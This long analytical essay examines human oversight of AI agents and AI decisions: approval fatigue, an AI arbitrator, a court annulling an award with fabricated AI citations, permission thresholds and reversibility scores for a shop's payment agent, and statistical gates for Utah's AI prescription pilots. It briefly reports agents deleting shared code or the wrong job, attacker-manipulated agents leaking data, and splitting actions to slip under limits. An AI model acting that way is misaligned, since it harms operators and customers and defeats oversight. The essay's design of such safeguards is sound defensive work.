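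Approval prompts for AI agents raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That rate could reflect either habit or sound judgement, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. To tell which, a developer would need to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

Browser warnings give some idea of how people respond to an AI agent's requests for approval. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded what people did when Chrome and Firefox warned them about a website. Chrome users clicked past about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, which often appear on harmless sites. In both browsers, people clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware warnings. People seem to learn which warnings are usually false alarms and ignore those. An agent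 that asks permission to read a file 50 times a day is therefore training its user to approve requests out of habit, including a request to delete the file.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, has launched a system in which an AI drafts the decision and a person signs it (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards. It handles two-party construction disputes, and both parties must agree to use it and to have the case decided on documents alone.

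According to American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a case goes through these steps:

1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
2. The AI produces an account of the case, a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the parties can comment on these.
3. The AI summarises and analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analysis.
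4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary, and issues it.

The parties' check is the best part of the design. A builder knows his own file and will notice if the summary leaves out his photographs of the cracked foundation. He also has money at stake, so he has more reason to speak up than an employee reviewing her two-hundredth case of the week. But he can only correct the AI's account of what he submitted. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, where it weighs one side's evidence against the other's.

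That part depends on the arbitrator. The American Arbitration Association describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary, with a human always deciding the outcome. Under its rules, however, both parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then validates and finalises. She has the decision authority, since nothing takes effect without her, but she starts from a finished answer, as the radiologists did.

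The published results concern speed and cost. The association's website cites early results of 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. But the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), and Troutman gives nearly the same percentages as savings the association expected. The figures are best read as projections until the association says how many finished cases they come from. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) reported that month that lawyers were excited about the tool but many didn't want to be the first to use it.

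The American Arbitration Association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), slides for a talk, describes tests against completed cases before the launch. The benchmark was "human parity", and the slides give no numbers. Parity is a fair standard for deciding whether to use a system, but it needs a definition. If two experienced arbitrators would agree in 85% of these disputes, an AI that matches past awards 85% of the time has reached parity, though its other 15% could still be either reasonable disagreements or blunders. The most informative figures would be how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft and how long they spend on the file before they do.

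Mondaq asks how an arbitrator can properly check the AI's output and still save time. She could read all the documents herself, but that is much of the work the AI was supposed to spare her, and if she reads only the summaries, she can't see what they omit. The parties' corrections only partly solve this problem, because neither side will point out an omission that helps it.

The American Arbitration Association has also publicised a survey, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), which found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. They may have seen it work well, but people who already trusted AI are also more likely to use it. We would also expect trust to grow among reviewers who are gradually checking less.

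### The annulled award

A Quebec case decided in April 2026 shows that an arbitrator's signature is weak evidence that the arbitrator checked anything. A care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for beds it had kept available. Their contract allowed 90 days to give written notice of a dispute, but the home gave notice almost three years after the authority's final refusal. A month after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

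In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award at the request of a care home and its trade association. The arbitrator had quoted an article that nobody could find and cited three court decisions and an arbitral award that don't exist. The reference numbers he gave for the court decisions belong to unrelated cases. He used no other authorities to support his own reasoning. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to an AI tool and given up checking its output. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the case as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

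The arbitrator may well have reached the right result. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was against public policy, noting that Quebec's Court of Appeal had accepted similar notice clauses. Sheehan could not correct ordinary legal errors in an award. He could annul this one only because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide their dispute, and that person hadn't decided it.

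Fake citations prove that nobody looked them up, but the arbitrator might still have made up his own mind after the hearing and then asked a tool for supporting cases. Sheehan answered that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who had searched for real cases might have changed his mind. That seems right, and it applies equally to an arbitrator who edits a well-written draft without constructing the argument herself.

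Sheehan limited his ruling. An award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only in a minor way or on a less important point, and a court hearing a full appeal might uphold a correct decision despite such a breach. The AI arbitrator's users, by contrast, agree in advance to a preliminary decision by software. But they also agree to a human review, so a loser could argue that signing the decision without one broke the agreement. The loser would struggle to prove this without access to the draft.

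Fake citations made this case easy to detect, but better models will produce fewer of them. Without them, the arbitrator's written reasons may not reveal that she relied too heavily on AI. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant swayed the human judges, yet none of their written explanations mentioned it. A record of the draft, the arbitrator's changes and the documents she opened would be better evidence of how much she relied on AI.

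Mistakes of this kind occur at higher stakes too. In November 2026, Mach (2026) reported in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* that a Canadian judge had found that the phantom citation undermined a decision against a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. Whether a person or an AI invented the citation, nobody caught it before the decision took effect.

Quebec's courts have responded with a rule based on the type of work instead of the stakes. Judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written themselves, but not to assess evidence, determine an outcome or draft reasons (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). This clear rule keeps judges from gradually coming to approve AI drafts. But it applies equally to parking tickets and murder trials, so it won't produce any evidence about whether AI could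 safely take over the smallest cases.

### Making review worth paying for

The low catch rates come from particular ways of setting up the work, which an operator can change, so they don't show that review is pointless.

One way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches is to plant some. Airport X-ray software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. A shop could likewise add 100 wrong refund decisions to its reviewer's queue over several months, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect. If she catches 60, her catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors also keep her alert by making errors less rare. But they have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. A $9,000 refund for a $40 toaster is easy to spot, so catching it doesn't show whether she would notice the misread policy on opened phones.

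The reviewer can also decide before she sees the agent's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think first, for instance by having them commit to an answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when suggestions came with a simple explanation. They also liked these designs least, which may be why software companies rarely offer them.

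Blind decisions cost more, so they make sense only at higher stakes. Suppose a quick review costs $6 and catches 60% of errors, while a blind decision costs $18 and catches 90%. With a 2% error rate, spending the extra $12 corrects another 0.6% of decisions, which is worth it when an error costs more than $2,000. The shop should then let the agent decide alone when an error would cost less than $500, use a quick review from $500 to $2,000, and have a person decide blind above that. If the quick reviewer catches only 20% of errors, a quick review is never the best choice. The agent should then decide alone up to $1,000, and a person should decide blind above that.

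Smaller caseloads may also help reviewers catch errors. A reviewer with 200 files and an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the shop lets the agent decide the lower-stakes half alone, she has nearly five minutes for each remaining file. Raising the threshold for review can therefore improve the checking of the cases above it, provided the shop doesn't cut her hours.

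AI can direct human review to the cases most likely to need it. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, about half of 80,000 women had their mammograms read by two radiologists, the usual practice. For the other half, AI software scored the images for risk, then two radiologists read the highest-risk images and one read the rest. This reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group, with similar rates of false alarms. The trial measured the combined performance of the software and the radiologists, so it doesn't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught.

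## Writing a threshold into an AI agent's permissions

A stakes threshold has no effect until software applies it to each action an agent proposes. Suppose the shop's refund agent now pays suppliers as well. It reads a $300 invoice from a phone case supplier and proposes to pay it. Before any money moves, a separate program called the permission check goes through four steps.

1. It identifies the kind of action from the tool the agent wants to use and the details of the request. Here, the agent wants to pay a supplier whose bank account the shop has already saved.
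2. It estimates what a mistake would cost. If the invoice is fake, the shop may recover nothing, so the possible loss is the full $300.
3. It adds what the shop's agents have already done. They paid this supplier $400 earlier in the week, which makes $700.
4. It chooses one of four outcomes: allow the action, allow it and have someone review it later, ask a person first, or block it. The agents may pay one supplier only $500 a week on their own, so the check asks a person.

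Without the third step, the payment would have gone through. The staff member who gets the request sees both invoices and may notice that they bill for the same delivery.

Details matter in the first step because the same tool can do both harmless and harmful things. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give each tool a cautious rating by default and lower it only for specific, narrowly defined requests. They warn that a database command beginning with "SELECT" normally just reads data but may still change something. Their software gives any tool it doesn't recognise the most cautious rating.

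### A rule for refunds and supplier payments

The table gives a complete rule for the shop. The amounts are running totals across all the shop's agents, over 30 days for each customer and seven days for each supplier.

| Proposed action | Allow | Allow, review later | Ask a person | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the card the customer paid with | Up to $200 | $200 to $2,000 | Above $2,000 | More than the customer paid |
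| Refusal of a refund | Up to $50 | $50 to $200 | Above $200 | – |
| Payment to a supplier's saved account | Up to $100 | $100 to $500 | Above $500 | An invoice already paid |
| New or changed bank account for a supplier | – | – | Always | – |
| Change to the agent's own limits | – | – | – | Always |
| Anything the check doesn't recognise | – | – | Always | – |

The limits in the "ask a person" column all come from the earlier $500 threshold, which corresponds to a $2,000 refund. A wrong supplier payment may lose the full amount, so its limit is $500 if the agent's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate are the same as for refunds. Wrongly refusing a $200 claim costs the customer $200 and the shop $300 in future profit, using the earlier invented figure.

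Whether later review can undo a mistake depends on the row. A staff member who finds a wrong refund the next morning may still get the money back, but if she finds a wrong supplier payment, she can probably only stop the next one.

In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) proposes four similar tiers based on stakes and reversibility: act automatically, act and notify someone, wait for approval, and never act alone. She sorted 41 AI incidents that had caused tangible harm into these tiers and placed 26 in the last. But she based the sorting partly on the harm that followed, which nobody knows yet when an agent asks for permission.

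The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own limits. In one of its case studies, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

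IMDA also advises organisations to deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This works for supplier payments, which can usually wait a day, but less well for refunds, because a customer whose request expires unanswered has in effect been refused. The shop should instead pass an unanswered refund request to a second member of staff.

All these limits constrain an agent only if software outside it enforces them, because agents sometimes exceed their authority. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in 2026, describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code.

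### What the published scales measure

Scales of agent autonomy measure different things, though they look like ready-made permission rules. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Knight essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, ranks agents by the role left to the user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ExxonMobil framework that rates what an agent can do on one scale and what it may do on another. The table shows the second scale. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the Knight scale and adds one for "agency", meaning what an agent can see and change.

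| Level | User's role (Knight essay) | What people do (ExxonMobil) | What the agent can affect (Safin and Balta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carry out the task, calling on the agent for parts of it | Nothing; it works only on text it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator | Make the decisions, with the agent's advice | Safe local tools |
| 3 | Consultant | Supervise the agent's actions | Nothing, but it can read outside sources |
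| 4 | Approver | Set goals and constraints | Records that people can cheaply correct |
| 5 | Observer | Set policies | Payments, final filings and official records |

An agent's level depends on the scale, so a vendor that advertises a "level 4" agent tells a buyer very little unless it names the scale. The shop's agent would be at level 4 on the Knight scale because it works alone until it reaches a consequential action. It would be at level 3 on ExxonMobil's if a spending limit counts as the safeguard that level requires for unapproved actions, and at level 5 on Safin and Balta's because it can pay suppliers.

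The Knight scale describes how involved the user is but not how much damage the agent could do. An agent that drafts reports and one that pays invoices can both be at level 4. The essay leaves open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. It also proposes that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, but a level 4 certificate wouldn't set the amount, whether $40 or $4,000, at which the agent must ask for approval.

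ExxonMobil's reviewers first rate an agent's capability, which sets the highest level they can allow. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the level until the risk is acceptable. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company runs one level below what their capability would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data under supervision. The other analyses reports from oil fields and could act on some of its findings, but it only gives advice, because nobody can correct a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

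This is a sensible way to avoid permitting an agent to do something just because it can. But the framework leaves the decisive question, whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing risk questionnaire and supplies no figure for it. It also gives each application a single level, while the shop needs different limits for refunds and supplier payments. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with two cases but leave its evaluation to later work.

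Safin and Balta's main contribution is to separate reversibility from approval. The shop decides which payments need approval, but whether it can recover a payment depends on the payment itself. A manager's approval may prevent a wrong payment, but it doesn't make one easier to recover. The shop can therefore reduce its risk by adding an approval or by making the action easier to undo. To make an action easier to undo, Safin and Balta suggest having the agent write a draft that changes nothing until a separate step makes it final. They also suggest building limits into the tool itself, so that it rejects any forbidden request, regardless of why the agent made it.

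Their scale doesn't account for the size of the loss. A $5 payment and a $50,000 payment are both at level 5, so the shop would still need a stakes threshold to treat them differently.

### When undoing the action doesn't undo the harm

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a public message doesn't meet the last condition, since people may already have read it. Similarly, if an agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, a backup of the list can't undo the disclosure.

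Published classifications disagree about email. IMDA treats sending messages as irreversible, and Anthropic's study of agent use counts an email to a customer the same way. Safin and Balta class email as reversible in an example where an agent in a public office sorts incoming documents and emails each to the department responsible. They are right for most documents, because a colleague who gets the wrong one can forward it. But if the document contains someone's medical history, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure to the wrong department. The classification should depend on the recipient and the contents as well as the tool.

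Bahidika's tiers let an agent send non-critical emails if it notifies someone who can revoke them. Nobody can revoke an email after it is sent, as she acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. The tier would work if the software held each message for ten minutes before sending it.

Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but only the change to the password can be undone. If the agent resets an account for an impostor, an engineer can lock him out an hour later, but he will still know whatever he read. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues call ExxonMobil's data repairs reversible, yet they also warn that an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data that depends on it. In both cases, the classification covers the first change but not what other people or systems do with it.

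Restoring a backup can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, putting back a saved copy of a file returned it to its original state but erased edits that someone else had made since. A shop that restored yesterday's order database to undo one bad change would lose today's orders. Merging the old and new versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the software had to leave conflicts between overlapping edits unresolved.

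In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built reversibility into a score. Their system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo what the agent proposes and gives each step a score from 0 to 1.

A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. Suppose the agent issues a refund and emails the customer to confirm it. The refund scores 0.75 because the shop could recover 75% of it, and the email scores 0 because it affects the outside world, so the whole sequence scores 0. This rule stops several harmless actions from hiding a permanent one. But the score doesn't depend on the amount, so a $4 refund scores the same as a $4,000 one.

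Blocking every action with a low score can reduce how well an agent does its tasks. Kang and colleagues tested six AI models on simulated customer service, blocking actions that scored below 0.8. On airline tasks, the four weaker models did better with the block in place. On retail tasks, the two strongest models lost more than half their average task score. The test measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it can't show whether the block prevented enough harm to justify the lower scores. The results do suggest that a shop should send most irreversible actions to a person instead of blocking them.

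### Small actions that add up

People can get around a limit on single actions by splitting large ones. A customer who wants $6,000 from an agent with a $2,000 limit can make four claims of $1,500. An agent can also split payments unintentionally if it learns that smaller ones go through faster. Running totals prevent this only within the period they cover, so a fraudster can get around a 30-day total by waiting until day 31. The shop should also cap the total refunded on each order at the price the customer paid.

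Splitting can also hide a leak. Bahidika describes an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends 25 small messages to an outside server. Each action looks minor, but together they leak the file. She calls this "tier laundering" and proposes a method, which she hasn't tested, that counts sensitive reads and outgoing messages over a whole session and applies stricter treatment once the count passes a limit.

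Waghmare and Sufi tested a related rule on recordings of an older AI model. Their rule requires approval when an agent that has read any data tries to contact an outside address that isn't on an approved list. In 29 of the recordings, an attacker had manipulated the agent into a harmful action. Their rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Across 1,209 ordinary sessions, the simpler rule would have produced 1,895 approval requests, and theirs only nine more. Their rule caught the 11 additional harmful actions because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the requests.

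The shop's agents need to share one set of totals. If ten agents each keep their own, they can together pay a supplier $5,000 a week under a $500 limit. The check must also reserve the amount before it allows a payment. Otherwise, two agents could look at the same total at the same moment, both see that another $300 would stay within the limit, and both pay.

Tracking totals for each customer still won't catch an error that affects many customers once. Suppose 50 agents misread the same policy and each wrongly pays 100 different customers $40. No customer gets more than $40, but the shop loses $200,000. A daily limit of $10,000 on all refunds would stop these payments much earlier. It would also stop valid refunds in the busy week after Christmas, so when refunds reach the limit, a person should look for a pattern and raise the limit if there is none.

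Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's guidance, uses this kind of cap for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total, set at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. The cap limits how much money can leave the company, but it wouldn't stop the agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another.

### Who classifies the action

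When an agent classifies its own actions, the mistake that led it to propose an action can also lead it to misclassify that action. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job might have belonged to someone else. If asked whether this was safe, the agent would probably have said yes, because it thought it had the right job.

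Anthropic's coding agent has an optional mode in which a separate AI classifier judges the riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and a person takes over.

In tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic says the mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. That seems right, and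 it is also a reason to use fixed dollar limits, since a program can compare $700 with $500 without interpreting anyone's consent.

Fixed labels have errors too. Developers often label their own tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft ratings for 481 tools and found that 118 differed. For 20 tools, the developers' labels would have let an agent act without approval where the draft ratings required it, and for 41, the labels would have required approval where the draft ratings did not. Neither set can be relied on as correct. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, his ratings matched only 75 of them and were more cautious for 67.

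 The shop has only a few dozen actions to classify, so its staff can settle each one by hand and write down why.

### How often agents do things that can't be undone

In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but agents take many actions in one task. If irreversible actions occurred at random, about 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share.

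The same study found that 80% of actions came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes misclassified actions as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the work that is hardest to check may get the least supervision.

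Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Most of these pauses had little to do with risk. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of pauses), and it stopped to request approval in 11%. An agent's questions are therefore a poor replacement for a permission check.

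Automatic checks can keep interruptions low. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats with the classifier on. After a block, the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking anyone. These self-reported figures don't show how many of the blocks were correct.

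Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but its data support a narrower requirement that covers only irreversible actions. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, this would produce about eight approval requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for someone to read each one properly. Anthropic's headline figures don't show how many of the irreversible actions already had a person's approval.

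## How much evidence justifies more authority

Approvals take time and money, so an operator that has set a threshold will eventually want to raise it. In Utah, for example, the company Doctronic has used an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Its written agreement with the state set in advance how many cases doctors would review before the chatbot could act alone.

### What Utah waived

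Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division won't act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals. The division also won't discipline a doctor whose name appears on such a renewal but who never dealt with the patient. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 more.

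Patients can still sue if the system harms them. But Doctronic doesn't have to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, as a telehealth provider normally would. Without that record, it's harder for patients or their next doctors to find a mistake.

The software may renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The original list ranged from vitamin D and allergy tablets to blood thinners and treatments for heart failure. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs low-risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats,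 have since been removed from the list over safety concerns, Perrone reported.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It must escalate the case to a Doctronic physician if it finds conflicting information, signs of complications, or complexity above "predetermined safety thresholds", which the agreement doesn't define. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

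These rules depend heavily on what the patient knows and remembers to mention. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August, Jaiswal and colleagues reported that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted in the newsletter article *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). A woman with a bleeding ulcer she hasn't noticed would answer every question honestly and have her blood thinner renewed.

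### Three phases and two ways to count them

Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which is attached to the agreement, sets out the phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

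Published accounts of the pilot disagree about these numbers. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the first 250 patients overall, as the agreement does, while Nonalgorithmic describes 250 requests in each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires a review of all of them. The state and the company can amend the proposal in writing, so some accounts may describe a later version.

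A total of 250 patients across 190 drugs is little more than one patient per drug. If 2% of them take blood thinners, the physicians see five such cases, and even if all five go well, the true error rate for blood thinners could be as high as 45%. The drug list has at least nine classes of medicine, so with 250 cases in each class, physicians would review at least 2,250 before dispatch, enough to notice if the software handled one class badly.

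The agreement also sets no thresholds that Doctronic must meet to move to the next phase, so that decision rests on the state's judgement. In phase one, Doctronic must report how often the software approves a request, how often physicians agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must separately report any harm it becomes aware of.

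Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The proposal's main evidence was a study by the company's own scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases. Diagnosing urgent-care patients is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop a long-term medication.

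### What a 98% gate can detect

Utah fixed this gap in its next agreement, with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. It can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescriptions are sent. They must then agree in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random sampling follows.

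More than 98% of 250 means at least 246 agreements, so the software passes with at most four disagreements. Suppose physicians would disagree with it 2% of the time in the long run. If the cases are independent, the chance of exactly d disagreements in 250 is

(number of ways to choose d cases from 250) × 0.02^d × 0.98^(250 − d)

This gives 0.6% for no disagreements, 3.3% for one, 8.3% for two, 14.0% for three and 17.7% for four. The total is 44%, so a system that misses the standard still passes almost half the time. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for the second gate, which allows at most nine disagreements.

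| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost none |

A system that passes the first gate with four disagreements has an observed disagreement rate of 1.6%. If its true rate were 3.6%, it would have four or fewer disagreements only about 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3.6% the one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest true rate that is still plausible given the result. Nine disagreements in 1,000 give an upper bound of about 1.6%.

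The second gate is a much better test, but physicians review each renewal only after the pharmacy has received the prescription. If a system with a 2% error rate passes the first gate, physicians will find about 20 renewals among the next 1,000 that they wouldn't have approved. They can phone the patient, and many errors will do no harm within a few days, but the weaker test still comes before the riskier step.

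Allowing retries weakens a gate further. A system with a 2% error rate that can take the first test three times, with 250 new requests per attempt, has an 82% chance of passing at least once. A company whose system fails should have to find and fix the cause before testing it again.

### Doctronic's figures

Doctronic's first results covered five months of phase one. Its software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When she asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate based on the information the software had gathered, according to Fierce Healthcare.

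Neither figure would pass Legion's gates. The 97% is also the more favorable of two possible counts, because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion. If Doctronic had required both physicians to approve, agreement could not have exceeded 91%. The true rate may well be closer to 97%, since a request for more information is a mild form of disagreement and the second physician usually thought it unnecessary. To find out, Doctronic would have to send some of the approved cases to a second physician too.

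Physicians also considered 31% of the software's clinical escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily, but the new approvals would be cases the software used to pass to a doctor, and its past agreement rate is weak evidence of how well it would handle them.

In October, KUER, a Utah public radio station, published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The journalists also found 13 renewals that were flagged for safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software.

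If the 13 renewals were among about 600 reviewed, the rate is 2.2%, with an upper bound near 3.4%. A physician could stop these renewals in phase one. In phase three, reviewers would sample only 5% to 10% of cases, so they would probably see just one of the 13, and only after the pharmacy had received it.

The low completion rate is harder to interpret. Some requests probably ended before any medical question arose, for instance because the drug wasn't on the list. But if the quarter of requests that the software completed were mainly the simplest ones, the agreement rate for them is weak evidence about the other three-quarters.

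### Agreement and correctness

Both companies' results measure agreement with physicians, which can be high even if the software is often wrong. With p for the error rate and q for the catch rate, as before, let s be the share of correct decisions to which the physician wrongly objects. She then disagrees in

p × q + (1 − p) × s

of all cases. Suppose the software is wrong 5% of the time and a hurried physician catches a fifth of the errors, as the least experienced radiologists did with wrong ratings. If she objects to 0.5% of correct decisions, the disagreement rate is 1.5%, and the software will usually pass a 98% gate. Now suppose it is wrong only 2% of the time, but a careful physician catches 90% of its errors and objects to 1% of its correct decisions. Disagreement rises to 2.8%, and the better system will usually fail. A company whose own doctors do the reviewing therefore benefits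 if they hurry. Planted errors and blind decisions would show how much of the agreement comes from careful checking.

A disagreement doesn't always mean the software was wrong. In Doctronic's study of urgent-care consultations, experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and preferred the software's in 36% of them. The physician and the software can also agree and both be wrong when they see the same incomplete information, as they would about the woman with the unnoticed ulcer.

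An agreement rate also treats all disagreements alike. Suppose one system makes four mistakes in 250 cases, each a needless allergy tablet that costs someone $50. Another makes one mistake in 250 cases, with a blood thinner, and the patient's internal bleeding costs $100,000 to treat. Both systems pass, and the second has the higher agreement rate (99.6% versus 98.4%), even though its one mistake cost 500 times as much as the first system's $200 total.

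Utah does collect some information on severity. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated its disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. All fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are more informative than the agreement rate, although the company made them itself. A gate could use such a scale directly, for instance by allowing four minor disagreements and no serious ones, but 250 cases would still be far too few to show that serious disagreements are rare.

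### The rule of three

Doctronic has reported no adverse events. To see how much that proves, suppose each renewal has a chance p of causing serious harm. The chance that n independent renewals all go well is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and

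p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, the limit that Lonkar uses for critical errors. With 600 renewals and no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200. To show that serious harm is rarer than one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 clean cases. Doctronic completed fewer than 600 in nine months, and at that pace it would need at least 37 years. A single case of serious harm would raise the requirement to about 47,000.

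Phase one's 600 clean cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. A physician approved each renewal before it went out, so the record shows how safe the software and the physician were together. The record also includes only harm that someone noticed and reported. A patient who has a stroke two months after a renewal may not connect the two, so counting clean cases requires following up with patients.

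The number of clean cases a company needs should depend on what a mistake would cost. Under the cost formula, review stops being worth its price when the error rate falls below k / (q × L), where k is the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. Combining that with the rule of three gives

n ≈ 3 × q × L / k

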